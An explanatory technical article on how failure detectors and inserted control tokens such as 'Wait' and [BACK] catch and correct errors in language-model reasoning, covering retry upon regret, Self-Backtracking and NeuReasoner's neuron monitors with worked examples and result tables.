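# Failure detectors and inserted control tokens for correcting language model reasoning

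## How a detector can interrupt a model's reasoning

A language model solving a mathematics problem writes out its reasoning as text, and it can make a mistake partway through and continue without correcting it. Some researchers try to catch such failures while the model is still writing. They build a failure detector, usually a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the model and predicts whether the reasoning has gone wrong or soon will. When the detector signals a failure, a controller, which is ordinary software running alongside the model, may end the reasoning early, start a new attempt or insert a word that prompts the model to check its work. The main alternative is to train the model to correct itself without outside help.

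Nearly all the evidence on detectors comes from open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters solving mathematics problems with known answers. The results may not apply to the largest commercial systems or to tasks without known answers.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each turn it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. A program picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the computation runs again on the longer text. For a question x and a reply of T tokens, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

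P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

This procedure never goes back to delete a token. It also does not depend on who wrote the earlier tokens, so a controller can insert a word of its own and the model will continue from it.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the token's vector of numbers from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and outputs a new vector, called a hidden state. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per hidden state, according to *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026). All this computation ends in the choice of a single token, so the hidden states can hold information that the text does not show, and failure detectors depend on that possibility.

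The chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Training makes a reasoning model's chain long, often thousands of tokens, and the model usually encloses it between opening and closing markers. Reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning has the model write many attempts at each problem, scores them, usually by whether the final answer is correct, and adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model is given no reasoning to copy, so a habit such as rechecking a sum becomes more common only if it raises the score.

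Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead trains a model to reproduce example texts. A small model can learn to produce long chains of thought from examples that a larger reasoning model wrote. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, describes both methods. Much of the research on failure detectors uses the smaller "distilled" models that the company released with DeepSeek-R1.

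### Why an early mistake stays

Three friends buy 17 notebooks at 6 euros each, get 15 euros off and split the bill. The notebooks cost 17 × 6 = 102 euros, the discount leaves 87, and each friend pays 29. If the model writes 17 × 6 = 108 instead, it will probably continue with 108 − 15 = 93 and 93 ÷ 3 = 31. Both later steps are correct arithmetic, so checking each one separately would not reveal the error. The final answer is still wrong because the model computes each new token from the preceding text, which contains the incorrect 108.

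The model may well be able to multiply 17 by 6. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "snowballing" for cases where a model supports an early mistake with further claims that it rejects when asked about them separately.

Longer chains of reasoning have more chances for error. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, and the model never corrects itself, a chain of t steps is free of error with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, a 100-step chain is free of error only 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) offer this formula as a rough guide in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, then show where it fails. Models that answer without a chain of thought make errors more often once their own earlier errors are in the context, whereas reasoning models largely avoid this effect. Reasoning models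 also correct some of their mistakes unprompted, so a detector is useful only for the mistakes they would have left uncorrected.

If the controller appends "Wait" after the first line, the model computes its next token from a text ending in "17 × 6 = 108. Wait", which a correction is likely to follow. If the model then writes that 17 × 6 is 102, the next steps give 87 and 29. The 108 stays in the text, but the later steps don't use it. If the first product had been correct, "Wait" would still have cast doubt on it.

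### The control loop and its four choices

In these systems, while the model writes, a controller reads some signal, converts it into a failure score, and intervenes if the score reaches a threshold. Designers choose which signal to read, what the score should predict, when to check the score against the threshold, and how to intervene.

Most detectors read hidden states, either at the last token of a reasoning step or averaged over many tokens. A step is whatever unit the designers divide the reasoning chain into, often the text between two blank lines. A few detectors read single neurons, which are units inside a layer that each produce one number per token. *NeuReasoner* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, tracks selected neurons over the last few steps and inserts a special token when their fluctuations match a known failure pattern. The simplest detectors use only the text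 or the token probabilities, such as how long the chain has grown, how often it backtracks, or how evenly the probability spreads over the possible next tokens. These need little or no access to the model's internals, so they are the baseline for other detectors. Reading hidden states is only worthwhile if it predicts failure better than a measure like word count does.

The meaning of an alarm depends on what the detector learned to predict. Wrong final answers are the easiest target, because a program can label thousands of chains by comparing their answers with a key. But this gives each chain only one label, so in the notebook example the faulty multiplication and the two sound steps after it get the same label. Training a detector to predict wrong steps requires a person or a stronger model to mark those steps.

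Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, use sampling to find where a chain of reasoning fails. They cut the chain at some step, let the model finish it several times from there, and take the share of correct endings as the chance of recovery. If 14 of 16 continuations succeed from the question alone but none succeed after the line 17 × 6 = 108, that line caused the failure. The same procedure identifies problems the model cannot solve from any starting point, where telling it to recheck won't help, and chains that remained recoverable to the end, where a second attempt may be enough. Detectors can also target loops, in which the model keeps returning to the same few approaches without making progress.

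An error in a model's reasoning does not always lead to a wrong final answer. If a model miscalculates 17 × 6 and then writes "Wait, 17 × 6 is 102", the text still contains the original error, so an error detector may correctly fire even though the final answer will be right. Goel and colleagues therefore score detecting errors separately from predicting wrong answers.

A detector can take one reading per problem or many. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that reads one hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. This reading could help decide how much effort a problem deserves, but it cannot identify a bad step. The probe in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) takes a reading at the end of every sentence and uses only the text up to that point, as any detector must if it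 is to interrupt the model. A detector that takes repeated readings may interrupt repeatedly, so designers often limit the number of interruptions, and Goel and colleagues allow three per chain.

The controller can insert a trigger token to set off a behaviour, or a plain phrase such as a request to check the last step. It can also discard the latest step and have the model write it again, sample several versions and keep the one with the lowest failure score, or restart the whole problem. When further reasoning looks pointless, it can insert the marker that closes the thinking, and the model moves on to its answer.

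Activation steering leaves the text alone and changes the hidden states. In the version that Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use, a vector ŵ of length one points in the direction that the detector associates with error, and the controller replaces each hidden state h by

h′ = h − α (h · ŵ) ŵ

The product h · ŵ measures how far the hidden state h extends in the error direction ŵ, and α sets how much of that component to subtract. Setting α = 1 removes all of it. Unlike an inserted word, which stays in the reasoning chain, a steered hidden state leaves no mark in the text, so it is harder to find out later why the model changed its reasoning.

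### Trained tokens and ordinary words

A trigger token can be a new entry in the model's vocabulary. The model has no learned response to a new token, so designers teach it one through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They prepare reasoning chains that contain a flawed step, the token, a diagnosis of the flaw and a corrected step, in that order, and train the model to reproduce what follows the token. Dong and colleagues leave the token itself out of the training objective, so the model learns to respond to it without being trained to produce it. The controller still decides when to interrupt. Designers can also define separate tokens for different problems, such as a wrong step or a loop. This method requires them to build training data and change the model's weights.

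"Wait" needs none of this because it already has an effect. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to finish. The controller suppresses the marker that closes the thinking and appends "Wait" instead, and the model rereads the question and counts three. The controller acts only because the model is about to stop, as the set-up has no failure detector.

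Training data explains at least part of why "Wait" prompts models to correct themselves. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted correction markers such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" in public training sets. The markers were abundant in two large sets written by reasoning models and almost absent from ordinary instruction data. But Tsui also found that "Wait" triggers corrections in models without reasoning training, so part of its effect presumably comes from the general text that every model is first trained on.

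Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) take a middle approach in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*. They add a new token, give it the same starting vector as "Wait", and train only that vector with RL.

### The linear probe

The commonest detector is a linear probe, and its formula is short:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is a hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and the constant b is then added to that sum. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps the total to a number p between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. The probe's designers read p as the probability of failure.

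To train a probe on final answers, they run the model on problems with known answers, save a hidden state from each chain, and attach the label y = 1 if the answer was wrong and y = 0 if it was right. They usually rescale every position in h first, so that it has mean zero and the same spread across the examples. Then they search for the w and b that minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

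plus a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. The term in brackets punishes confident mistakes most: a failure to which the probe gave p = 0.01 costs far more than one at p = 0.4. The language model itself does not change.

The penalty matters because there are often few training examples. Yuan and colleagues train on 100 problems, while a hidden state has thousands of numbers. With more weights than examples, a probe can fit its training data perfectly by chance, and only a test on new problems will reveal this. To pick a layer, designers commonly divide the training problems into five parts, train a probe for each layer on four of them, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring. They choose the layer with the best average score, and should report its performance on a separate set of problems that played no part in the choice.

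The probe's training and test data must be split by problem, so that no problem appears in both sets. Hidden states from the same reasoning chain closely resemble each other, as do those from different attempts at the same problem. If some of these are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the problem.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that a linear probe tests whether the hidden states contain some information, not whether the model uses it. Even a probe with a high, properly measured score might be predicting failure from values in the hidden states that have no influence on what the model writes next.

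### Counting the alarms

A detector's recall is the share of failures that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound steps that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged steps that are failures. The table applies these measures to invented counts for one detector, which checks 1,000 steps from a weak model and then 1,000 from a strong one.

| | Failing steps | Of these, flagged | Sound steps | Of these, flagged | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
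|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 200 | 160 | 800 | 80 | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Strong model | 20 | 16 | 980 | 98 | 80% | 10% | 14% |

The detector is equally good in both rows, in the sense that recall and false-alarm rate do not move. Precision collapses all the same, because the strong model offers few failures to find and many sound steps to flag by mistake. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and a share π of failing steps,

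precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

and this falls towards zero as π does.

The harm from false alarms depends on how often an interruption spoils sound reasoning. Suppose interruptions repair half of the failing steps they hit. For the strong model that makes 8 repairs, and the gain is gone if one in twelve of the 98 false alarms spoils a sound step. For the weak model it makes 80 repairs, and all 80 false alarms would have to spoil a sound step to cancel the gain. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) describes such harm in distilled reasoning models that, when forced to continue, reopened subproblems they had already settled and drifted to a wrong answer.

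The remaining measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.6 and three successes score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC makes detectors easy to compare, but like recall and the false-alarm rate, it doesn't account for how rare failures are. When failures are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its AUROC is high.

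The controller needs a score threshold to decide when to interrupt. By default, Goel and colleagues use the one that maximises recall minus the false-alarm rate, which ignores how rare failures are. They also define a stricter threshold that only 1% of sound examples exceed. If a detector checks each step of a sound 40-step chain and the steps are independent, a false-alarm rate of 10% per step would leave only about 1.5% of such chains uninterrupted, while a rate of 1% would leave about two thirds. Neighbouring steps tend to score alike, so real false alarms will cluster and leave more chains uninterrupted, but a modest per-step rate can still interrupt most of the sound chains.

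## Early experiments: detector-triggered retries and training on corrected mistakes

GPT-4o could sometimes fix an error when a user asked it to check a finished solution. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), from Meta and two universities, asked why a model with that ability doesn't correct the error at once, before building further steps on it. They tested two ways of getting a model to do this. One used a probe to trigger retries, and the other put mistakes and their corrections into the training data.

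### Artificial problems with one main kind of mistake

Ye and colleagues trained small models from scratch on iGSM, a dataset of word problems written by a program. The program also produces the solutions, so the researchers could insert a mistake at any step and know it was wrong. In one problem, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and Central High has as many film studios as the sum of those two numbers. Other quantities depend on these, and the question asks for one of them. The arithmetic stays easy because all numbers wrap around at 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7.

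Each sentence of a solution first names a quantity and then calculates it. The most common mistake is to name a quantity before calculating the others it depends on. For example, the number of school daypacks in a film studio depends on how many film studios Central High has, so the model makes this mistake if it starts the daypack sentence before it has calculated the number of film studios.

The models used a modernised version of GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters according to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a later review of such methods. One group of models was trained on problems of up to 15 operations and tested on up to 23, and another was trained on up to 21 and tested on up to 32. Each test had 4,096 problems, and a solution counted only if every step was right. The models scored 99% or more on problems no longer than those in training, but about 78% at 23 operations,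 so nearly all the mistakes come from problems longer than those in training.

### Retry upon regret

The probe reads the model's last layer just after the model has named a quantity, and predicts whether that quantity is ready to calculate. It consists of a linear probe and a small trainable change to the model's input embeddings, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Across all the quantities in a problem, the probe was right 99% of the time, although the model had been trained only on correct solutions. But the probe detected the model's first mistake in a solution only about 60% of the time.

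The 60% figure is more useful for a controller because it measures recall on mistakes the model actually makes. The 99% figure is computed mostly on quantities the model did not pick.

Ye and colleagues call their procedure "retry upon regret". A controller checks the probe after each sentence. If the probe signals a mistake, the controller deletes the sentence and the model writes it again, with random sampling so that the new sentence can differ. The controller allows ten retries per solution. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, retrying raised accuracy on problems of 23 operations from 77.7% to 80.1%. Beam search, a standard method that keeps several partial solutions and continues the most probable ones, reached 79.1% with 32 candidates.

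The researchers then replaced the probe with a perfect detector, which used the program that generated the problem to identify mistakes. Accuracy rose to 85.1% with ten retries and 87.0% with fifty. They described the difference between the two detectors as 99% versus 100% accuracy, and concluded that retries help much only if the detector is almost perfect. But the probe caught only about 60% of the model's own mistakes, so a detector that fell a little short of perfect might still do much better than the probe.

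Better detection alone would not have corrected most failures at 23 operations. Without retries, 22.3% of solutions failed. Using the probe corrected about a tenth of these, and using the perfect detector with fifty retries corrected about four tenths. A retry samples again from the same probabilities, so the model may repeat the mistake. In part 2.1 of the series, Ye and colleagues found that some mistakes can be predicted from the hidden states before the model starts writing its solution. These mistakes do not depend on an unlucky choice of token, so sampling again is unlikely to remove them.

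### Pretraining on mistakes and corrections

The alternative was to change the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns to predict tokens. Before each correct sentence of a solution, with a fixed probability, the researchers inserted the start of a wrong sentence, naming a quantity that could not yet be computed, and then a special [BACK] token. A model trained on this text can write [BACK] itself and continue the solution. The mistake stays in the text, and generation needs no probe or controller.

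With insertion probabilities of 5%, 10% and 50%, accuracy at 23 operations was 83.9%, 90.6% and 93.6%. All these models trained on the same number of tokens as the model trained on data without errors, so they saw fewer problems.

Even with a 20% insertion probability, the models wrote [BACK] fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, which suggests that this training did not make errors much more common. A correct sentence was still the most likely continuation at each point, while the errors were spread over many different quantities. Leaving the wrong words out of the training objective, so that the model was never trained to produce them, made little difference.

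Ye and colleagues also tried to add the skill afterwards, by fine-tuning a model that had trained on error-free solutions. They used LoRA, a common method that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. It failed whether they used half as much data as in pretraining or the same amount. In the conference slides for *Physics of Language Models*, the best LoRA result is 83%, and the smallest matrices could lower accuracy to 65%. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, worked but took as many tokens as pretraining.

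The table gives accuracy in percent for the longest problems in two of the test families, and the average over all the tests, including the easy ones. The last three rows show the better of two training runs, which biases their results slightly upward. The fine-tuning rows use a 20% insertion probability, and the LoRA row shows the setting with the best average at that probability.

| Method | 23 operations | 32 operations | All tests |
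|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free training, no retries | 77.7 | 82.5 | 91.5 |
| Retries with the probe, at most 10 | 80.1 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| Retries with a perfect detector, at most 10 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 95.7 |
| Retries with a perfect detector, at most 50 | 87.0 | 94.2 | 96.6 |
| Pretraining with 50% errors and [BACK] | 93.6 | 93.9 | 97.5 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on errors and [BACK] | 79.0 | 86.8 | 92.9 |
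| Full fine-tuning on errors and [BACK] | 88.3 | 95.6 | 96.9 |

Ye and colleagues take these results as a strong sign that correcting errors is a different skill from retrying at random. The results on 23-operation problems support this, but those on 32-operation problems are less clear, because a perfect detector with fifty retries did as well as pretraining on errors. On the 32-operation problems, the probe was the main weakness, and resampling worked well enough when a reliable detector triggered it.

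Real mathematics texts rarely come with labelled mistakes, so the researchers also tested artificial ones. They took a sentence from later in the correct solution, inserted its opening too early and added [BACK]. Making these insertions requires no understanding of the problem, and some are not actually mistakes, because the quantity could already be calculated. Accuracy at 23 operations still rose to 91.0% with a 20% insertion probability, but at 50% it fell to 61.1%, well below the model trained without errors.

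### Self-Backtracking

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, also trained models to produce a token that marks a mistake, but they used it to guide a search. Their main task was Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can make 62 from 2, 39, 45 and 10 by computing 45 − 39 = 6, then 10 × 6 = 60, then 2 + 60 = 62.

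They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on 500,000 examples. Half were correct solutions. The others began correctly, took one wrong step and ended with a backtrack token. A wrong step could be a dead end, a false calculation or a use of numbers that were not available, such as following 45 − 39 = 6 with 39 + 6 = 45, when 39 is already gone. For a question x, a correct beginning s and a wrong step e, training minimises the average of

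−log P(s | x) − log P(backtrack | x, s, e)

together with the usual objective on the complete solutions. The formula has no term for the probability of e, so the model learns to respond to wrong steps without practising them. These examples also stop at the backtrack token, whereas in iGSM a correction follows [BACK]. The Countdown model therefore learns to flag a bad step, and a search program has to arrange the repair.

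The program samples N continuations and keeps those without a backtrack token as candidate answers. It picks about √N of the others, removes the last step from each and resamples from there, for up to b rounds. It then returns the candidate the model gave the highest average probability per token. With b = 0, the program never goes back, and the token only filters out bad attempts.

The filtering brought most of the gain. In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Yang and colleagues report these accuracies for the 1-billion model, on targets that had appeared in training with other numbers:

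| Training and generation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only, most probable token each time | 28.6% |
| With backtracking examples, most probable token each time | 28.9% |
| With backtracking examples, N = 32, b = 0 | 70.7% |
| With backtracking examples, N = 32, b = 1 | 73.5% |

The second row shows that the new training data did not help a model that wrote a single answer in the ordinary way. Sampling 32 attempts takes more computing than writing one, so part of the later gain may come from the extra attempts. But when the researchers sampled 32 answers and used a separately trained scoring model to choose among them, accuracy was only 25.6%. Going back more than once added little, because the second round of attempts closely resembled the first. With the same search, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 68.8%, which was worse than the smaller model.

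The researchers then ran the search on the training problems, kept the correct solutions and fine-tuned the model on them. They did this three times. Without search, the resulting model averaged 79.6% over familiar and new targets and wrote 34 tokens per answer. The search with N = 16 and b = 1 averaged 72.8% and used the equivalent of 355 tokens per answer. After the three rounds, the model mostly wrote good solutions directly.

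On a second task, finding the shortest path through a maze of 30 by 30 squares, the backtracking examples raised accuracy from 50.8% to 83.0% without any search. Three rounds of further fine-tuning raised it to 95.6%. It is not clear why the same kind of data helped immediately in mazes but not in Countdown. Both tasks have exact rules and short steps, and the 2025 paper leaves general reasoning to future work.

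### Tokens from the model and tokens from a controller

In these experiments, the model can emit the correction token itself, as it does after training on [BACK], or an outside detector can decide when to intervene, as in retry upon regret. Self-Backtracking combines the two designs, since the model flags the step and a program deletes it. NeuReasoner also combines them, but in a different way, using trained trigger tokens.

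When the model emits the token itself, nobody has to read its hidden states or run extra software. But the model has to be trained to do this, and in iGSM that took a great deal of training. The designers also can't control correction separately, because it depends on the same weights that produced the mistake. Making the model more cautious normally means training it again, and if it doesn't emit the token, there is no second system to catch the mistake.

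An outside detector can work without changes to the model's weights. Its designers can raise the threshold, cap the number of interventions, record every alarm or switch the detector off. But they need access to the hidden states throughout generation, and they have to handle false alarms. A detector also doesn't supply a correction. In iGSM, the probe could only trigger another attempt, and the model often could not produce a better one. This explains why later designers looked for interventions stronger than a plain retry.

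### What larger models have confirmed

Models with billions of parameters can learn to emit control tokens. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* describes a reset token that makes the software discard everything the model has written so far. According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B learned to use this token through fine-tuning and became safer than models fine-tuned only on safe answers. However, the experiment tested for harmful content, and the model starts over instead of repairing a step of reasoning.

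*LogicTrack* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning steps in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each training example contains a wrong step, a backtrack token and a continuation verified by a logic checker. The models are fine-tuned on these examples with LoRA, the method that failed in iGSM. An important difference is that the iGSM models had never seen a correction before fine-tuning, while a general model has read large amounts of ordinary text.

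The advice to put corrections into pretraining therefore remains untested on full-size models, at least in the controlled form that Ye and colleagues used. It seems too strict, since distilled reasoning models learn to recheck their work from fine-tuning. General pretraining may already supply some of the ability to correct mistakes, as Tsui's results with "Wait" suggest.

*Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) applies detector-triggered retries to a larger model, Llama 3 8B. The controller monitors the model for a sudden reversal in the direction of its hidden states, and acts only if the model's uncertainty about the next token also points to an error. It then rolls back the recent text and adds a steering vector, which changes the hidden states for the new attempt. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 44.0%, compared with 28.8% when the same model always took the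 most probable token. The method used about three times as many tokens. Because it also steers the model, we cannot tell how much retrying alone would have helped. Yuan and colleagues found an error signal in hidden states that they judge to be diagnostic and not causal, so even a good detector may not show the controller what to change.

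## NeuReasoner: neuron monitors and trained trigger tokens

NeuReasoner (Dong and colleagues, Peking University, April 2026) uses a controller that monitors selected neurons and inserts a trigger token when it detects a failure. The token makes the model diagnose the failure before it attempts a repair. A controller that only deletes a bad step and has the model generate another gives the model no information about what was wrong.

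The researchers built the system for six open reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Four are distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two belong to the Qwen3 family. Of the six benchmarks, four cover mathematics, one covers science and one covers programming.

### Three kinds of failure

NeuReasoner has one detector for errors within a single step, one for loops across several steps, and one for overthinking on easy problems. Dong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to find errors and loops in reasoning chains, so the instructions they gave it define what counts as an error or a loop.

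An error within a step can be wrong arithmetic, a division by zero, a theorem used outside its conditions, a conclusion that does not follow, an invented value, or a case dropped without proof. The instructions exclude reasoning that is merely inefficient or circular.

A loop is a run of at least three paragraphs that makes no progress. For example, the model might rewrite x = 5 − y as y = 5 − x and then as x + y = 5, or switch back and forth between two methods without ruling anything out. A long derivation does not count as a loop if it narrows the range of possible answers.

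The researchers built the overthinking detector by comparing neuron activity on pairs of questions of very different difficulty, rather than by looking for wasted passages. It identifies easy questions from the first few steps, on the assumption that the model needs little reasoning to answer them. It therefore cannot stop a chain that becomes redundant later, when the model has solved a hard problem but keeps rechecking the answer. *NEAT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case. It also monitors neurons, but to find the point where the model has already reached a correct solution, and it needs no training.

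*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides reasoning failures differently, starting from overthinking, unsupported deductions and underthinking, which means abandoning an approach too early. It represents the chain as a tree of reasoning states and defines each failure by how a step relates to the state before it. NeuReasoner has no detector for underthinking. If its loop detector mistook underthinking for a loop, the controller would prompt the model to change its approach again, which would probably make the problem worse.

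### How the researchers choose the neurons

Dong and colleagues look only at the middle layer of each model, because earlier research found the richest information in intermediate layers. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward neurons, which process each token separately. The researchers use the word "neuron" for both.

They first measure how much each unit contributes to each token the model writes. For this they use a method that Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DePass*. It runs the model once, freezes the attention weights and neuron activations at the values they took, and then splits each hidden state into a sum of parts, one for each unit. The attribution score of unit c at token t is

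φ(c, t) = w · h(t, c)

Here h(t, c) is the part of the hidden state that comes from unit c, and w is the vector the model uses to compute the score of the token it wrote, before turning scores into probabilities. A high φ means that the unit pushed the model towards that token.

At every token in a chosen passage, the researchers list the k units with the highest scores, then keep only the units that appear in every list. For example, if the top three units at three successive tokens are {4, 9, 17}, {4, 17, 30} and {2, 4, 17}, they keep units 4 and 17. The passage depends on the failure. It is the faulty step for an error, the opening steps of the repeated attempts for a loop, and the first few steps of the chain for an easy problem. The researchers call the selected units the "Mixture of Neurons".

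The units for errors and for easy problems were mostly feed-forward neurons, while those for loops were mostly attention heads. This is plausible, since a model must draw on earlier text to repeat an earlier attempt.

The selection rule uses only the failing passages, so a unit that contributes strongly to all mathematical writing, correct or incorrect, would also pass. The researchers compare failures with successes only in the next stage, when they study how the selected units behave. They also never switch these units off to see whether failures become rarer, so they have not shown that the units cause the failures.

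To compare failing and sound reasoning, NeuReasoner pauses the model after each step and has GPT-5 check it. If GPT-5 finds a failure, NeuReasoner returns to the preceding step and samples again, which gives a bad and a good continuation of the same text. In the bad continuations, the units for errors spiked sharply and the units for loops rose and fell periodically. The relevant units were active only at first on easy questions but stayed active on hard ones.

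### From neuron activity to a few numbers

To give the detectors a compact description of these patterns that works for passages of any length, Dong and colleagues use the Fourier transform, which breaks a series into waves of different frequencies and measures the strength of each.

For one neuron over a window of T tokens, they take the size of each activation and ignore its sign. They then subtract the average, which leaves a series y₁, …, y_T that varies around zero. The power at j cycles per window is

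P(j) = |Σ y_t e^(−2πi j(t−1)/T)|²

where the sum runs over all tokens in the window. Dividing each P(j) by the total power gives the shares p(j), which add up to 1. The spectral entropy measures how evenly the power is spread over M frequencies:

H = −(1 / log M) Σ p(j) log p(j)

It is 0 if all the power is at one frequency and 1 if every frequency has the same share.

In an invented window of eight tokens, a neuron's activations are 1, 1, 1, 9, 1, 1, 1, 1. Subtracting the average, 2, gives −1, −1, −1, 7, −1, −1, −1, −1. This is a constant −1 plus a single jump of 8 at the fourth token. A constant has no power at any frequency above zero, so all the power comes from the jump, which contributes 8² = 64 at each of the four frequencies. Each frequency therefore has 1/4 of the total power, and H = 1.

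Suppose a neuron's activations are 5, 3, 1, 3, 5, 3, 1, 3. Subtracting the average of 3 leaves 2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0, which is a wave with two full cycles. All the power is at that frequency, so H = 0.

| Invented series | Power at 1, 2, 3 and 4 cycles | Spectral entropy | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spike | 64, 64, 64, 64 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Regular wave | 0, 64, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three detectors use spectral entropy, and each adds features suited to its failure. The loop detector adds the largest share of power at any single frequency, since a periodic pattern concentrates its power at one frequency. The easy-problem detector adds the share of power in the lower half of the frequencies, which is large when activity drops once and then stays flat. The error detector adds the share in the upper half and the logarithm of the total power. It needs the total because entropy does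 not depend on the size of the changes in activity. If the spike in the example stood twice as far above the other values, H would still be 1, but the total power would rise from 256 to 1,024.

These features do not record where in the window a spike occurred, so moving the 9 to any other token leaves every number in the first row unchanged. The error detector can therefore detect that something went wrong in the last few steps, but the model has to locate the mistake.

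For errors and loops, the window covers the most recent two, four or eight steps, with a blank line marking the end of each step. When a new step begins, the oldest one drops out. The software keeps running sums, so the work per token stays roughly constant regardless of window length. On MATH-500, switching among these lengths changed the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

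### The three classifiers

Each detector is a small neural network with three fully connected layers. It takes the features of the selected neurons and outputs the probability of the type of failure it detects. Unlike a linear probe, it can learn combinations, such as a spike that matters only if it occurs in two neurons together.

Dong and colleagues trained these classifiers on questions from Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a public set of questions with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They removed questions whose text overlapped with their test benchmarks. They had two of the smaller distilled models answer the questions repeatedly to produce a variety of failures, and GPT-5 marked the tokens where each failure occurred. They needed only about 20 labeled reasoning chains, which gave about 5,000 training samples, one per token.

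They then measured the classifiers on held-out data. Accuracy here is the share of samples that a classifier labels correctly.

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Error within a step | 0.871 | 0.848 |
| Loop across steps | 0.862 | 0.936 |
| Easy problem | 0.944 | 0.951 |

The detectors find most of the failures in the test data, including about 85% of the errors. But NeuReasoner does not report precision, so we do not know how many of the alarms are false. Accuracy is not a substitute, because it depends on the mix of failing and sound samples in the test set, which the paper also omits.

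The test may be narrower than 5,000 samples suggest. The researchers split the data at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, but do not say whether tokens from one chain could appear in both sets. If they could, the classifiers had an unfair advantage, because neighbouring tokens in a chain share most of their window. If the split kept chains whole and the test set was in proportion to the training set, the results would rest on four or five chains. The figures also measure agreement with GPT-5's labels, and the researchers do not describe any human check of those labels.

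### Training the model to respond

The classifiers only detect failures. To teach the models how to respond, Dong and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite solutions from the same dataset so that each contained a failure and a recovery.

To create an error example, GPT-5 copies the first two to four steps of the original solution, then makes a plausible mistake of a specified type, such as a wrong sign or a dropped case, in the next important step. The trigger token comes directly after the faulty step, followed by a fixed sentence acknowledging an error a few steps back. GPT-5 then quotes the wrong passage, explains the mistake in one to three sentences, and solves the problem correctly.

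One example in NeuReasoner is the problem of counting the positive integers n for which (n + 1)² + 2016 is a perfect square m². With u = m − (n + 1) and v = m + (n + 1), this becomes uv = 2016, and n + 1 = (v − u)/2. The number 2016 has 36 divisors, which form 18 pairs, and the faulty step gives 18 as the number of solutions.

The diagnosis after the trigger token is that v − u must be even, or n would not be a whole number. So u and v are both even or both odd, and since their product is even, both must be even. Substituting u = 2u′ and v = 2v′ gives u′v′ = 504. Since 504 has 24 divisors, it has 12 factor pairs. The solution includes a check that no pair gives n = 0, and the correct answer is 12.

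For a loop, GPT-5 writes three to five paragraphs that sound reasonable but get nowhere. A second trigger token follows, then a summary of the failed attempts, an analysis of why they failed, and a plan for a different approach. In the researchers' example, the problem is to find how many pairs of integers satisfy x² + xy + y² = 91. In the loop, the model finds that 364 − 3y² must be a perfect square, tries to rule out values of y using remainders, and hesitates to check the values one by one.

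The supposedly new approach multiplies the equation by 4 and rewrites it as (2x + y)² + 3y² = 364. This gives the same condition as before, that 364 − 3y² must be a square. The solution then tries every y from −11 to 11, which is the enumeration the model had avoided while looping, and correctly finds 24 pairs. The loop ended because the solution carried out a plan the model already had. If much of the training data resembles this example, the loop trigger may teach the model to stop hesitating more than to find new methods.

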